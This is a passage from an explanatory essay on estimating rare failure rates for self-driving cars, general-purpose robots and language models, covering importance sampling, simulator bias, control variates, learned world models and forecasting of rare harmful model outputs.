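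A search for rare failures needs a measure of danger that changes before the car crashes. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the shortest time to collision in each run, and counts the run as a failure if that time drops below a threshold. In the cross-entropy method, the tester runs a batch of simulations, shifts the sampling toward the most dangerous ones and repeats. Multilevel splitting instead copies the runs that get close to a collision and continues each copy with different random events. If one run in ten passes the first danger level, and one in ten of those passes each further level, the tester can estimate a one-in-a-million chance of failure with six levels while only measuring chances of about one in ten.

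Many adversarial searches look for individual failures without estimating their probability. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that earlier work concentrated on this kind of search, called falsification. A newer example is *CounterScene* (2026), which takes recorded scenes that ended safely and changes what another driver does. In one scene, a vehicle that had kept its distance behind the automated car accelerates into it instead. Such a crash may not reveal a weakness in the automated car, since no car can avoid every driver who is determined to hit it.

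### A confident underestimate

An importance sampler is correct on average only if it has some chance of generating every situation in which the car can fail. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that missing one kind of failure can produce an estimate that is much too low but looks precise.

A numerical version of their example has one variable, the speed of another car, which follows a bell curve. The automated car crashes if that speed is more than 4 standard deviations above average or more than 3.6 below it. Suppose the search finds only the crashes with fast cars, and the tester centers the simulated speeds on 4 standard deviations above average.

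In real traffic, the automated car would crash with a fast car in about 32 runs per million and with a slow one in about 159, for a total of 191. After 10,000 simulated runs, the tester's estimate would be close to 32 per million, about a sixth of the true rate, with an apparent relative error of only 2%. The simulator would generate a slow enough car about once in 70 trillion runs, so the results would not reveal the missing crashes, and running more simulations would only reduce the apparent error.

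A partial safeguard is to keep drawing a tenth of the runs from ordinary traffic. A crash with a slow car would then appear about once in 63,000 runs. This works only for failures common enough to appear occasionally in plain simulation.

Arief and colleagues propose a stronger remedy. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, along with some safe situations, and then sample around the most likely points in each part of it. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability, which may be too high but shouldn't be too low. The guarantee holds only if increasing a variable never turns a failure into a success. Speed in the example breaks this condition, because a slow car becomes safe when it speeds up to the average. To apply the method here, the tester would have to know that slow cars were a separate danger, which the search had missed.

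### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) is a prominent attempt to apply importance sampling to a real car. Feng, Sun and colleagues surrounded the car with simulated vehicles that drove like the people in large recordings of human driving. At selected moments, a neural network raised the probability that one of these vehicles would do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

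The network learned by trial and error. Training penalized it for crashes with large weights, which pushed it to produce those crashes more often and so reduce their weights. Most moments in traffic are irrelevant to crashes and would have obscured the useful ones, so Feng and colleagues discarded them. This removed 99.78% of the time steps in the basic experiment.

A network that learns only from its own tests can also avoid the penalty by no longer producing a certain type of crash. In one version of the experiment, the network trained this way underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues prevented this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy, which tried a dangerous maneuver 1% of the time regardless of what the network had learned.

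In simulations of 400 meters of two-lane highway, plain sampling needed 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. The new method, which simulates adversarial traffic and weights the results, needed 91,000 on average, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100. Crashes were 20,000 times as common in the adversarial traffic as in normal traffic, but the reduction in runs was smaller because a few crashes had much larger weights than the rest. For trips of 25 kilometers, the method was about 940 times faster than plain sampling.

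Feng and colleagues checked these results against 234 million plain simulations. At the crash rate they found, those simulations contained only about 37 crashes. That is enough to confirm the overall rate to within about a third, but a type of crash that made up 5% of the total would have had a 15% chance of not appearing. Even this check would be impractical for a much safer car.

They then drove a real Lincoln MKZ on two test tracks in Michigan, among virtual vehicles. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Plain testing would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track, over 100,000 times as many.

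The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio and its own from high-precision satellite navigation. The tests therefore covered its planning software, steering and brakes, but not whether its cameras and lidar could detect other traffic. Feng and colleagues also simplified their models of human drivers for the track tests to keep the work manageable. The estimated crash rate is thus for a car that is always given every vehicle's position, among drivers less realistic than those in the main simulations. Feng and colleagues varied traffic and road shape in the experiments but left other parts of the driving environment, such as weather, for future work.

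Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, has since addressed the problem of perception. Its *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a system that adds virtual road users to a vehicle's live sensor data as the vehicle drives around a track. The full onboard software has to detect them, so the test includes perception, but its validity depends on how realistic the artificial sensor data is.

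### Sensors, physics and other people's reactions

Even efficient sampling estimates the failure rate only in the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, attribute the sim-to-real gap partly to differences in what the sensors see, such as lighting and the texture of objects. Many simulators rebuild a street from recordings of a real drive. Waymo notes that the images from some of these systems break down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route. An emergency swerve is such a departure, so the images may be least realistic when the car is in the most danger.

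Errors in a simulator's physics can also turn a crash into a near miss. A braking car travels v²/(2μg) before it stops, where v is its initial speed, g is gravity and μ describes the road's grip. If the simulator sets μ at 0.7, a car braking from 72 kilometers per hour stops in 29 meters. If the real road is wet and μ is 0.5, the car needs 41 meters. With an obstacle 35 meters away, the simulated car stops 6 meters short of it, while the real one hits it at 27 kilometers per hour.

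Other people's reactions are harder to model than grip. The simplest simulators replay recorded traffic, in which every other vehicle repeats its original path. If new software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind won't slow down in response. More advanced simulators let other road users react. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds using nuPlan, a public collection of driving scenes. One measure was whether the car came within a second of a collision. At intersections, the correlation between the two kinds of simulation was only about 0.43 for this measure, so which scenes appear dangerous can depend on the simulator.

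In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that nobody can validate a simulator once and for all. The three were researchers at Mobileye, which favors formal rules for safe driving over statistical tests. They imagine a simulator that perfectly predicts one driving program's accident rate. Engineers then replace the program with one that, once in 100 million cases, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old program never behaved that way, so the simulator's makers had no reason to model how people would react.

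An example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows that a simulator's accuracy for one driving program doesn't guarantee its accuracy for another. A software update creates the same difficulty for a mileage record. They conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving program itself, which is a stronger claim than the example supports. Earlier comparisons of the simulator with real driving are still useful evidence if the new program behaves much like the old one, but they are weakest if it drives in a new way.

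Waabi has tried to express the whole sim-to-real gap as one number, and claims a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator (Urtasun, 2025, *Simulator realism*). According to the University of Toronto's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators*, Waabi recreates real drives in the simulator and measures how much the vehicle's path differs between the two. This is a sensible test because it includes the combined effect of errors in the simulated sensors and physics. But an average can hide the cases that matter. If the paths matched perfectly in 997 scenes out of 1,000 and not at all in the other three, a score could still be 99.7%, and those three might be the only ones in which the real vehicle would crash.

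### Hazards missing from the simulator

Some dangers don't appear in the simulator at all, because nobody thought to include them. Let m be the rate at which these missing hazards cause serious crashes on the road. If N simulated miles produce no crash, the rule of three limits the rate in the simulator to 3/N, but the rate on the road can still be as high as

3/N + m

More simulation reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The table assumes that hazards missing from the simulator cause one serious crash per 10 million miles, and that the simulator is otherwise perfect.

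| Simulated miles without a crash | Upper bound in simulation, per billion miles | Upper bound on the road, per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 30 | 130 |
| 1 billion | 3 | 103 |
| 100 billion | 0.03 | 100.03 |

After the first billion simulated miles, another 99 billion lower the upper bound on the rate of serious crashes on the road by only 3%. Importance sampling can't help either, because it can't increase the frequency of situations the simulator never generates. To show directly that these missing hazards cause fewer than one serious crash per 10 million miles, a developer would need to drive 30 million real miles without such a crash. The second premise therefore still applies fully to everything the simulator leaves out.

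### Correcting a simulator with real runs

An inaccurate simulator can still be useful if its errors are consistent enough to measure. The tester can run the same situations in the real world and in the simulator, then use the difference to correct the results of a much larger set of simulations.

Suppose a car's closest distance to another vehicle averages 9.6 meters across 100 real situations. Simulations of the same situations average 11.0 meters, so the simulator overestimates the distance by 1.4 meters on average. Another 10,000 simulated situations average 10.5 meters, and subtracting 1.4 gives a corrected estimate of 9.1 meters. This is lower than the real average because, in simulation, the 100 situations were slightly easier than the other 10,000.

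Statisticians call the general method control variates. It multiplies the simulated results by a factor b:

estimate = average of (real − b × simulated) over the pairs + average of (b × simulated) over the extra simulations

The example used b = 1. Luo and colleagues derive the best value of b and the resulting variance, which measures how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the whole study. With n pairs, k extra simulations and a correlation of c between the real and simulated results,

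variance of the estimate = (variance of one real result / n) × (1 − c² × k/(k + n))

With unlimited simulation, k/(k + n) approaches 1, and the last factor becomes 1 − c². Each real run then counts as much as 1/(1 − c²) real runs without a simulator.

| Correlation between real and simulated results | Each real run counts as up to |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 run |
| 0.5 | 1.3 runs |
| 0.7 | 2.0 runs |
| 0.9 | 5.3 runs |
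| 0.99 | 50 runs |

The gain is small until the correlation is very high. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, a simulator at NVIDIA predicted how close a real automated car came to other vehicles at intersections, with a correlation of 0.995. Using 138 paired runs and 781 extra simulations, they estimated the average distance as precisely as 807 real runs would have. At that correlation, each real run could have counted as 100 with unlimited simulation, so the number of simulations limited the gain.

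The same method failed for a four-legged robot following speed commands, because the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07. Luo and colleagues then used some of the pairs to train a model that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to about 0.62 but left fewer pairs for the estimate. They reported that the benefit was equivalent to running 38% more real tests. However, the variances they report differ by only 6%, and about 6% more real tests would have achieved the same reduction.

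Prediction-powered inference works in much the same way, and its users call the correction from the pairs the rectifier. Badithela and colleagues applied it to a robot arm that picks up objects. In two tests, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59, they needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.72 could have halved the number. They saved less partly because their method fixes b at 1 instead of adjusting the correction to the strength of the correlation. In a third test the correlation was about zero, and the simulations didn't help.

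With b = 1, a poor simulator can make the estimate worse. If the real and simulated results have the same variance, their difference has 2(1 − c) times that variance, so the correction reduces the uncertainty only when the correlation c is above 0.5. Fitting b to the data avoids this problem, because b then shrinks toward zero as the correlation disappears.

Researchers are still working on ways to get more from biased simulators. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) points out that more simulation doesn't bring proportional gains while real data remain scarce, and asks whether a deliberately mismatched simulator might sometimes be better for evaluation than a closely matched one. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) uses paired correction while a robot is learning, because mixing simulated and real data fails when the simulator is badly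 biased.

### Pairing and rare failures

These successes all concern average performance. Luo and colleagues state that their method may not fully capture safety-critical concerns, and they leave measures of extreme risk to future work. A formula for those measures would not be enough to solve the problem.

When a failure either happens or doesn't, and real and simulated failures are equally rare, the correlation c is almost exactly the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces in the same runs. A correlation of 0.9 means that the simulated car crashes in about nine in ten of the situations where the real car crashes, and the tester needs real crashes to measure that share.

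Suppose the car fails in one real run in a million. Collecting 30 failures would take about 30 million real runs, and 30 failures are still too few to measure the share precisely. Those runs alone would give the failure rate to within about 36%, without a simulator. A more realistic 10,000 paired runs would have a 99% chance of producing no real failure, in which case the correlation would be impossible to calculate.

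The correlation between simulated and real results for an easily measured quantity, such as distance to other vehicles, may not hold in emergencies. It is estimated mostly from ordinary traffic, where the simulator has plenty of data and little goes wrong. A simulator could predict ordinary following distances almost perfectly and still get the grip of a wet road wrong in every emergency.

Even after n pairs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n per run on the rate of real failures that the simulator doesn't predict. For 10,000 pairs, that bound is 300 per million runs, even if the simulated failure rate is one per million. For rare failures, paired correction therefore has the same 3/n limit that simulation was meant to overcome. A tester can avoid this limit only by assuming that the simulator's accuracy in ordinary driving extends to failures.

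### Learned world models

Until recently, engineers had to build most of a simulated world by hand or reconstruct it from recordings. A driving world model is a neural network that learns from video to generate what a car's cameras would see next if the car followed a given path. Waymo's version, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind, and produces both camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users or send the car along a new route.

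Such a model could help with hazards a fleet has never encountered, because Genie 3 was trained on a much wider range of video than any fleet records. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. The incident behind Waymo's flood recall happened about two months after the announcement, so the ability to generate a flood is not enough. Someone has to think to simulate one and vary its depth and appearance, and the simulated water has to produce the sensor readings that real floodwater would.

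Waymo's announcement describes its demonstrations as highly realistic but gives no measurements. One of its main claims is that the model can simulate what would have happened if the car had driven differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists similar claims for Genie 3 and several academic models. These claims are difficult to check because no camera recorded the alternative. A generated scene can look convincing even if the other drivers would have acted differently.

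Researchers can check a world model's predictions against real crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), by a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used dashcam videos of 100 accidents. The group gave each model an image from just before the collision and the path the camera car took. When the image came from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of the scenes, respectively.

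The models avoided the crashes in unrealistic ways. In one scene, Vista made a van vanish as it crossed the road. In another, where a car was about to hit the one ahead, Vista kept the distance between them constant. Often the camera car left the path the researchers had specified. The likely cause is that the training data contain almost no collisions. Crashes are rare, and the drivers who collect the data usually resolve dangerous situations in time, so the models probably learned to predict safe outcomes for such situations.

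Using such a model as a simulator would badly bias the result. If the model removed about nine in ten crashes, the software would look about ten times safer than it is. Importance sampling would worsen the bias, because it concentrates the runs on the situations the model gets wrong.

The Wisconsin group trained its own model on both ordinary driving and accident videos, and it generated the collision in 86% of the same scenes. The group then tested the model on recordings made from a real van while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model led to the correct choice, braking, in 100% of 30 decisions, compared with 30% for Vista. The dummy hadn't appeared in training, so this is good evidence that accident videos help, though it comes from only six crossings at low speed.

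Even that model generates far too many false collisions to measure a crash rate. It generated collisions in 8% of uneventful clips from the accident collection and in no more than 1% of clips from nuScenes, a standard set of ordinary driving. A false-collision rate of 1% is low enough for choosing between braking and driving on, but much too high for counting rare events. If one scene in 100,000 really leads to a crash, then among a million scenes the model would reproduce about nine of the ten real crashes and, at that 1% rate, add about 10,000 that never happened.

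General video models are also weak at simulating what happens after an impact. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, tested eight of them on collisions between vehicles. One measure compares the vehicles' total momentum just before and just after the impact, and a perfect score is zero. Real and physically simulated crashes scored 0.31, mainly because it is hard to measure speeds from video. The models scored between 0.68 and 0.96. In one clip from Google's Veo 3.1, two vehicles almost stopped when they collided and then sped up again for no reason.

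Chen and colleagues gave the worst score, 1, to any clip in which the vehicles never touched, so a high average could come from impossible collisions or from missing ones. Additional training on crash videos improved one model's score from 0.89 to 0.65, still about twice the score of the reference crashes. None of the eight models was a dedicated driving simulator like Waymo's, so the results don't show how well Waymo's would do.

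The motion after an impact matters a great deal for estimating injuries and for testing what the software does next, but hardly at all for counting crashes. The Cruise taxi, for example, dragged a pedestrian after its software misclassified the first impact. A simulator could have revealed that fault only by reproducing both the movement of a person under a car and the sensor readings that led to the error.

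## Measuring rare failures in general-purpose robots

The mile is a natural unit of exposure for a driverless taxi because the taxi has one job. A general-purpose robot uses a learned model to do many jobs in many places. In one hour it might wipe a counter, carry a pot of hot soup and help someone out of a chair. The rule of three applies to such a robot as it does to a car, but a tester first has to decide what counts as exposure, how much harm is tolerable, and whether safe work on one task is evidence of safety on another.

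### What to count

Hours are the simplest unit, but some hours carry more risk than others. A home robot might stay switched on all day and move for only two hours. If its manufacturer counts all 24 hours, a record of 30 million hours without an injury contains only 2.5 million hours of movement. The upper bound on the injury rate per hour of movement is then 12 times the bound calculated from all 30 million hours. If the robot spends 5% of its moving hours near knives, heat or frail people, and every injury happens then, the injury rate during that work is 20 times the average for all moving hours.

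Task attempts are closer to what a customer asks for, but they need a rule for when an attempt ends. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) tested models that learn many tasks from human demonstrations. Robots turning a mug right side up succeeded more often in the lab than in simulation. In the lab, a person decided when to stop each trial, while the simulator stopped after a fixed time. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the lab trials, the lab success rate was similarly low.

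There is also no human injury rate for each task to serve as a benchmark, as the crash rate does for driving. Calculating one would require both the number of injuries and the hours people spend on the task. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, mentions a set of robot-safety tests that draws on hospital injury reports. Those reports show how people get hurt, but not how many hours they spend on each task. A human rate might also be the wrong comparison because it would include injuries people cause to themselves, such as most cuts from chopping vegetables, while a robot doing the same task could only injure someone else.

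Customers choose the robot's tasks and describe them in their own words, whereas a car's passengers can choose the destination but not a different kind of work. Choromanski and colleagues tested five tasks with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including rephrased requests, typing errors and other languages. A customer could easily produce a combination that wasn't tested.

### Thirty million hours

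Suppose a regulator allows at most one serious injury per 10 million hours of work. That limit isn't extreme, since a million robots working eight hours a day (2.9 billion hours a year) could cause 292 serious injuries a year and still meet it. But it is about 50 times lower than the human rate of serious crashes in driving. Waymo's human benchmark is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or about 5 per million hours at 25 miles per hour. At that rate, the same robots would have about 15,000 serious accidents a year.

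By the rule of three, showing that a robot meets the limit takes 30 million hours of operation without a serious injury. A thousand robots would need 3.4 years running nonstop, or more than ten years at eight hours a day. If the tester decided in advance to allow one serious injury, the test would take 47 million hours, or 5.4 years with the same fleet running nonstop.

The robots' software would have to stay the same throughout. If the manufacturer updated the model every month, a thousand robots running nonstop would collect only 730,000 hours on each version. Even with no injuries, the upper bound for each version would be 41 times the limit.

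A learned model can improve on average while losing a particular skill, which makes it hard for the manufacturer to show that each new version is no worse than the last. The Toyota team took a model trained on many tasks and trained it further on individual ones, which usually helped. But in a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the further-trained model succeeded in only 33.5% of trials, far less often than the original model. In 89 of 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position. That failure is usually harmless, but further training could also damage a skill that protects people, such as stopping when a hand gets in the way.

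### A thousand kinds of work

Suppose the robot does 50 kinds of task in 20 kinds of place, for a total of 1,000 combinations. If each combination needs its own bound at the same limit, testing would take 30 billion hours, or about 3,400 years with 1,000 robots running nonstop.

Even a robot ten times safer than the limit requires would be unlikely to pass. If it caused one serious injury per 100 million hours in every kind of work, it would still injure about 300 people during the test. About 260 of the 1,000 kinds of work would have at least one injury and therefore fail.

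A regulator that approved each kind of work separately would also have to allow for some passing by chance. If the failure rates for all 1,000 kinds were just above the limit, about 50 would pass at 95% confidence. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error among the tests. Each kind of work would then need ln(20,000)/r hours without a failure, or 99 million, instead of ln(20)/r, or 30 million.

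The correction isn't necessary for the single claim that every kind of work meets the limit. That claim succeeds only if all 1,000 kinds pass, and any unsafe kind has at most a 5% chance of passing. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, applied the correction to such a claim when they compared two robot models on three tasks, so their evidence was somewhat stronger than they reported.

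### When results can be pooled

The total of 30 billion hours comes from treating each kind of work as if a different machine did it. Pooling the results across kinds of work could reduce the total to 30 million hours, but only with further assumptions.

The easiest assumption to defend is that customers will use the robots for the same mix of work as in the test. Under that assumption, 30 million hours without an injury put the average injury rate below the limit, however much the tasks differ. But a kind of work that takes up 0.1% of the time has only 30,000 of those hours, so its injury rate could be as high as one per 10,000 hours, or 1,000 times the limit. A low average rate would do little to protect a care home that bought robots only for that work.

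If every kind of work had the same injury rate, the pooled bound would apply to each of them. This is hard to believe of folding towels and carrying boiling water, and a clean record can't confirm it. Here are two imaginary robots that each work 30,000 hours on each of the 1,000 kinds:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate in 999 kinds of work | 1 per 20 million hours | zero |
| Injury rate in the remaining kind | 1 per 20 million hours | 1 per 20,000 hours |
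| Injuries expected in the test | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance of a clean test | 22% | 22% |

Robot A's failure rate is within the limit in every kind of work, while Robot B's is 500 times the limit in one kind. Both robots are equally likely to complete the test without a failure.

An assessor could make the intermediate assumption that rates differ between tasks but come from a common distribution. The insurance study that combined Waymo's records from four cities did this, so its estimate for each city drew partly on data from the others. Those records included crashes, which made it possible to estimate how much the cities differed. If no robot has injured anyone, the data contain almost no information about how much the tasks differ, so the assessor's prior determines how much the evidence from one task counts toward another.

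A better reason to pool test results across tasks is that the tasks share a safety mechanism. Suppose a robot's arm presses against a person once per 1,000 hours, and a force limiter prevents serious injury unless it fails. To meet the limit for such injuries, the limiter must fail in no more than one in 10,000 of these contacts. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure would show this, and a laboratory running one test a minute could finish in three weeks. The result would apply to every task in which the limiter works the same way, and would still hold after updates to the learned model that don't affect the limiter.

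This argument covers only the injuries that the limiter can prevent. A robot needs very little force to spill boiling water or hand someone the wrong pills. The argument also assumes a rate of contact with people, which could rise if the robot's work or its model changes.

### What robot tests measure now

Most robot studies measure how often a robot completes its task. According to Snyder and colleagues, they usually run only 10 to 60 trials for each setting, because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026), a later study of how to train large behavior models, shows the labor involved. Its acknowledgments list five people for checking the quality of the evaluations and three for evaluation and data collection.

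The 2025 Toyota study was unusually thorough. It included 1,800 trials on real robots, with tasks as difficult as coring an apple and installing a bicycle brake rotor. The team ran 50 real trials for each combination of task, model and test conditions, and usually 200 in simulation. The people judging the real trials didn't know which model controlled the robot. The team tested the models in random order and used an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places.

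The team aimed for tasks on which the models would succeed about half the time, where differences between models are easiest to see. It calculated 95% intervals with a Bayesian method that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, which gives 37% to 63% for 25 successes in 50 trials and 43% to 57% for 100 in 200. These intervals are narrow enough to show a large improvement, but they provide almost no information about an event that should happen once in millions of attempts.

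Recording errors would also matter much more when failures are rare. A separate group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of those it rechecked. Disagreement at that rate hardly matters when the success rate is near 50%. But if people misjudged even one trial in a thousand in a test for one-in-a-million failures, nearly all the recorded failures would be mistakes.

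The table applies the rule of three to attempts in which nobody gets hurt. It assumes 20 attempts an hour and pools all tasks as if they were equally dangerous.

| Attempts without an injury | Upper bound on injuries per attempt | The same bound in working time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 17 | one every 50 minutes |
| 500 | 1 in 167 | one every 8 hours |
| 1,800 | 1 in 600 | one every 30 hours |
| 600 million | 1 in 200 million | one every 10 million hours |

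If nobody was hurt in Toyota's 1,800 real trials, that record alone would be compatible with an injury every 30 hours. The reasons to believe the robots were safer than that are their design and supervision, not the number of trials.

A success rate can't replace an injury rate, because a robot can wash every dish and still knock a child aside on its way to the sink. A low success rate doesn't imply injuries either, since a robot that never moves fails every task without hurting anyone. Developers would have to record harmful contact, dropped objects and near misses separately, even in trials that end in success.

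### Comparing one version with another

A developer that updates its model every few weeks needs to find out quickly whether the new version is worse. It can't extend an ordinary test until the result is significant, so Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential test called STEP. The developer sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the permitted 5% chance of error over them. This lets the developer check the results after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

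In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding model succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. With a maximum of 50 trials, STEP would have detected the difference after 19 trials of each version. STEP is less able to detect small differences. In another experiment, a robot put a carrot on a plate in 68 of 100 trials when other objects were nearby 20% of the time, and in 59 of 100 when they were nearby 40% of the time. The test could not reach a decision, because the difference was 9 percentage points and its standard deviation from chance alone was about 7. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming such a difference would require setting the maximum at about 500 trials in each condition.

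Comparing injury rates requires far more attempts. To distinguish a rate of one injury per million attempts from one per two million, with 95% confidence and 80% power, a developer would need about 37 million attempts with each version. A sequential test could stop somewhat earlier, but it would still need dozens of injuries or a very long period without any. Such a test can show within a day that an update has made a robot worse at folding towels, but it cannot show that quickly that the update has doubled the risk of a broken wrist.

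### Simulated robots

Simulation has the same limits for robots as for cars, and contact between objects adds a further difficulty. In one of the paired tests described earlier, Badithela and colleagues used five attempts at picking up each of 60 real objects, along with up to 700 additional simulated objects. The average width of their 90% confidence interval fell from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. The real objects were mostly toy kitchen items, which the researchers treated as representative of the objects a robot would encounter.

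Another of their results is more worrying for safety. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59 when objects started in any of four positions, one harder than the rest, but about zero when the researchers left out the hard position. The simulator reproduced the difficulty of the hard position but didn't predict which of the easier attempts would go badly. In a mature robot, many serious failures would probably occur in attempts that looked easy.

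Choromanski and colleagues replaced the conventional simulator with Veo, Google's video generator, which they trained further on recordings of robots. Veo takes the robot's next movements and an image of the scene, and generates what the robot's four cameras would show. The robot's model uses the generated images to choose the next movements, and the process repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

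The researchers compared these predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini robot model. The simulator ranked the versions well on ordinary tasks, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. For the best version, it correctly predicted that new backgrounds would lower success more than extra objects on the table, and that unfamiliar objects to pick up would lower it the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it was based on only a few types of change. Developers can use such rankings to choose between versions, but a certifier needs accurate success rates.

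Generated video is more useful for finding hazards that would be dangerous to stage. In one simulated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. When the researchers recreated these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. The simulations revealed these faults but did not measure how often they would occur in homes.

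Eight seconds is also too short to capture many household accidents. A robot might put a hot pan down correctly, and a child might reach it five minutes later. Choromanski and colleagues report that generating consistent video for a minute or more is still unsolved, and that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. A simulator that makes such errors can't give a reliable count of broken objects.

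### Estimating rare outputs

If the learned model causes most of the risk, a tester might examine the model directly instead of waiting for the robot to fail. Researchers have developed ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output, but the evidence so far comes from language models, not robots. The Gemini robot models build on a model trained on images and text, so some of the methods might transfer, though not necessarily with the same accuracy.

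A robot that chooses its movements once a second makes 36 billion choices in 10 million hours. If every bad choice caused a serious injury, the probability of a bad choice would have to be below about 3 in 100 billion for the robot to average less than one serious injury in that time. If only one bad choice in a hundred caused an injury, the limit would be about 3 in a billion.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on language models small enough that they could check the estimates against the true values. The models had one, two or four layers, far smaller than any commercial model, and received random sequences of tokens (words or parts of words). Each method estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for what comes next. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in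 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true values by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling favors inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having favored them. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find an input that causes the rare output. It records the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs and uses their distribution to estimate the chance of values extreme enough to produce that output.

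In the better version of activation extrapolation, the researchers split each recorded set of internal values into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated quantities can still reach extreme values together.

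Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. A robot developer wouldn't have those probabilities, because the test is meant to measure them. Even in the experiment, an output with a probability of one in a billion would have appeared only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its true rate was known only to within about 50%.

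In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed the need for this adjustment. They report that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest outputs and therefore estimates their probability as zero. Their method applies multilevel splitting to the values inside the model, starting from typical values and moving in stages toward those that would produce the rare output. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model.

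When underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates, the older extrapolation method could do better because its estimates tended to be too high. An overestimate is usually the less dangerous mistake when setting a safety limit, so the more accurate method isn't necessarily the better choice. Parulekar and Liu's method also depends on a simplified description of the model's typical internal values, which may be wrong in the extreme region that matters.

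All these experiments concern a single token, and Wu and Hilton point out that developers could simply filter out a dangerous token. Harmful behavior usually takes many steps. Whether a robot scalds someone depends on a series of movements, each of which may look normal, and on the weight of the pot and the position of the person's arm. To estimate the probability of a scald, a tester would need accurate models of both the kitchen and the robot's software.

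### Forecasting from the most dangerous inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used full-size commercial models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, they measured each request's probability of producing a harmful answer. A request with a one-in-a-million probability will almost always look safe in a single trial, but knowing that probability still helps in estimating risk.

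They then looked at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. In their method, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by the same factor with each tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm has shrunk by a third. Continuing the pattern gives:

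| Number of requests | Chance of harm from the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for help in making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve.

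A factor of ten may be enough to warn a developer that a problem is coming, but for the robot in the example, it is the difference between one serious injury per 10 million hours and one per million. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, and the new requests always came from the same source as the old ones. A robot that moves from laboratories to homes faces a much larger increase and a change of source.

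Like using near misses to predict crashes, the method works only if the most dangerous inputs in a small sample are milder versions of those that eventually cause harm. If a robot's minor failures are dropped cups and its worst failure is giving someone the wrong medicine, studying more dropped cups won't help predict the medicine error.

### Behavior in tests and in use

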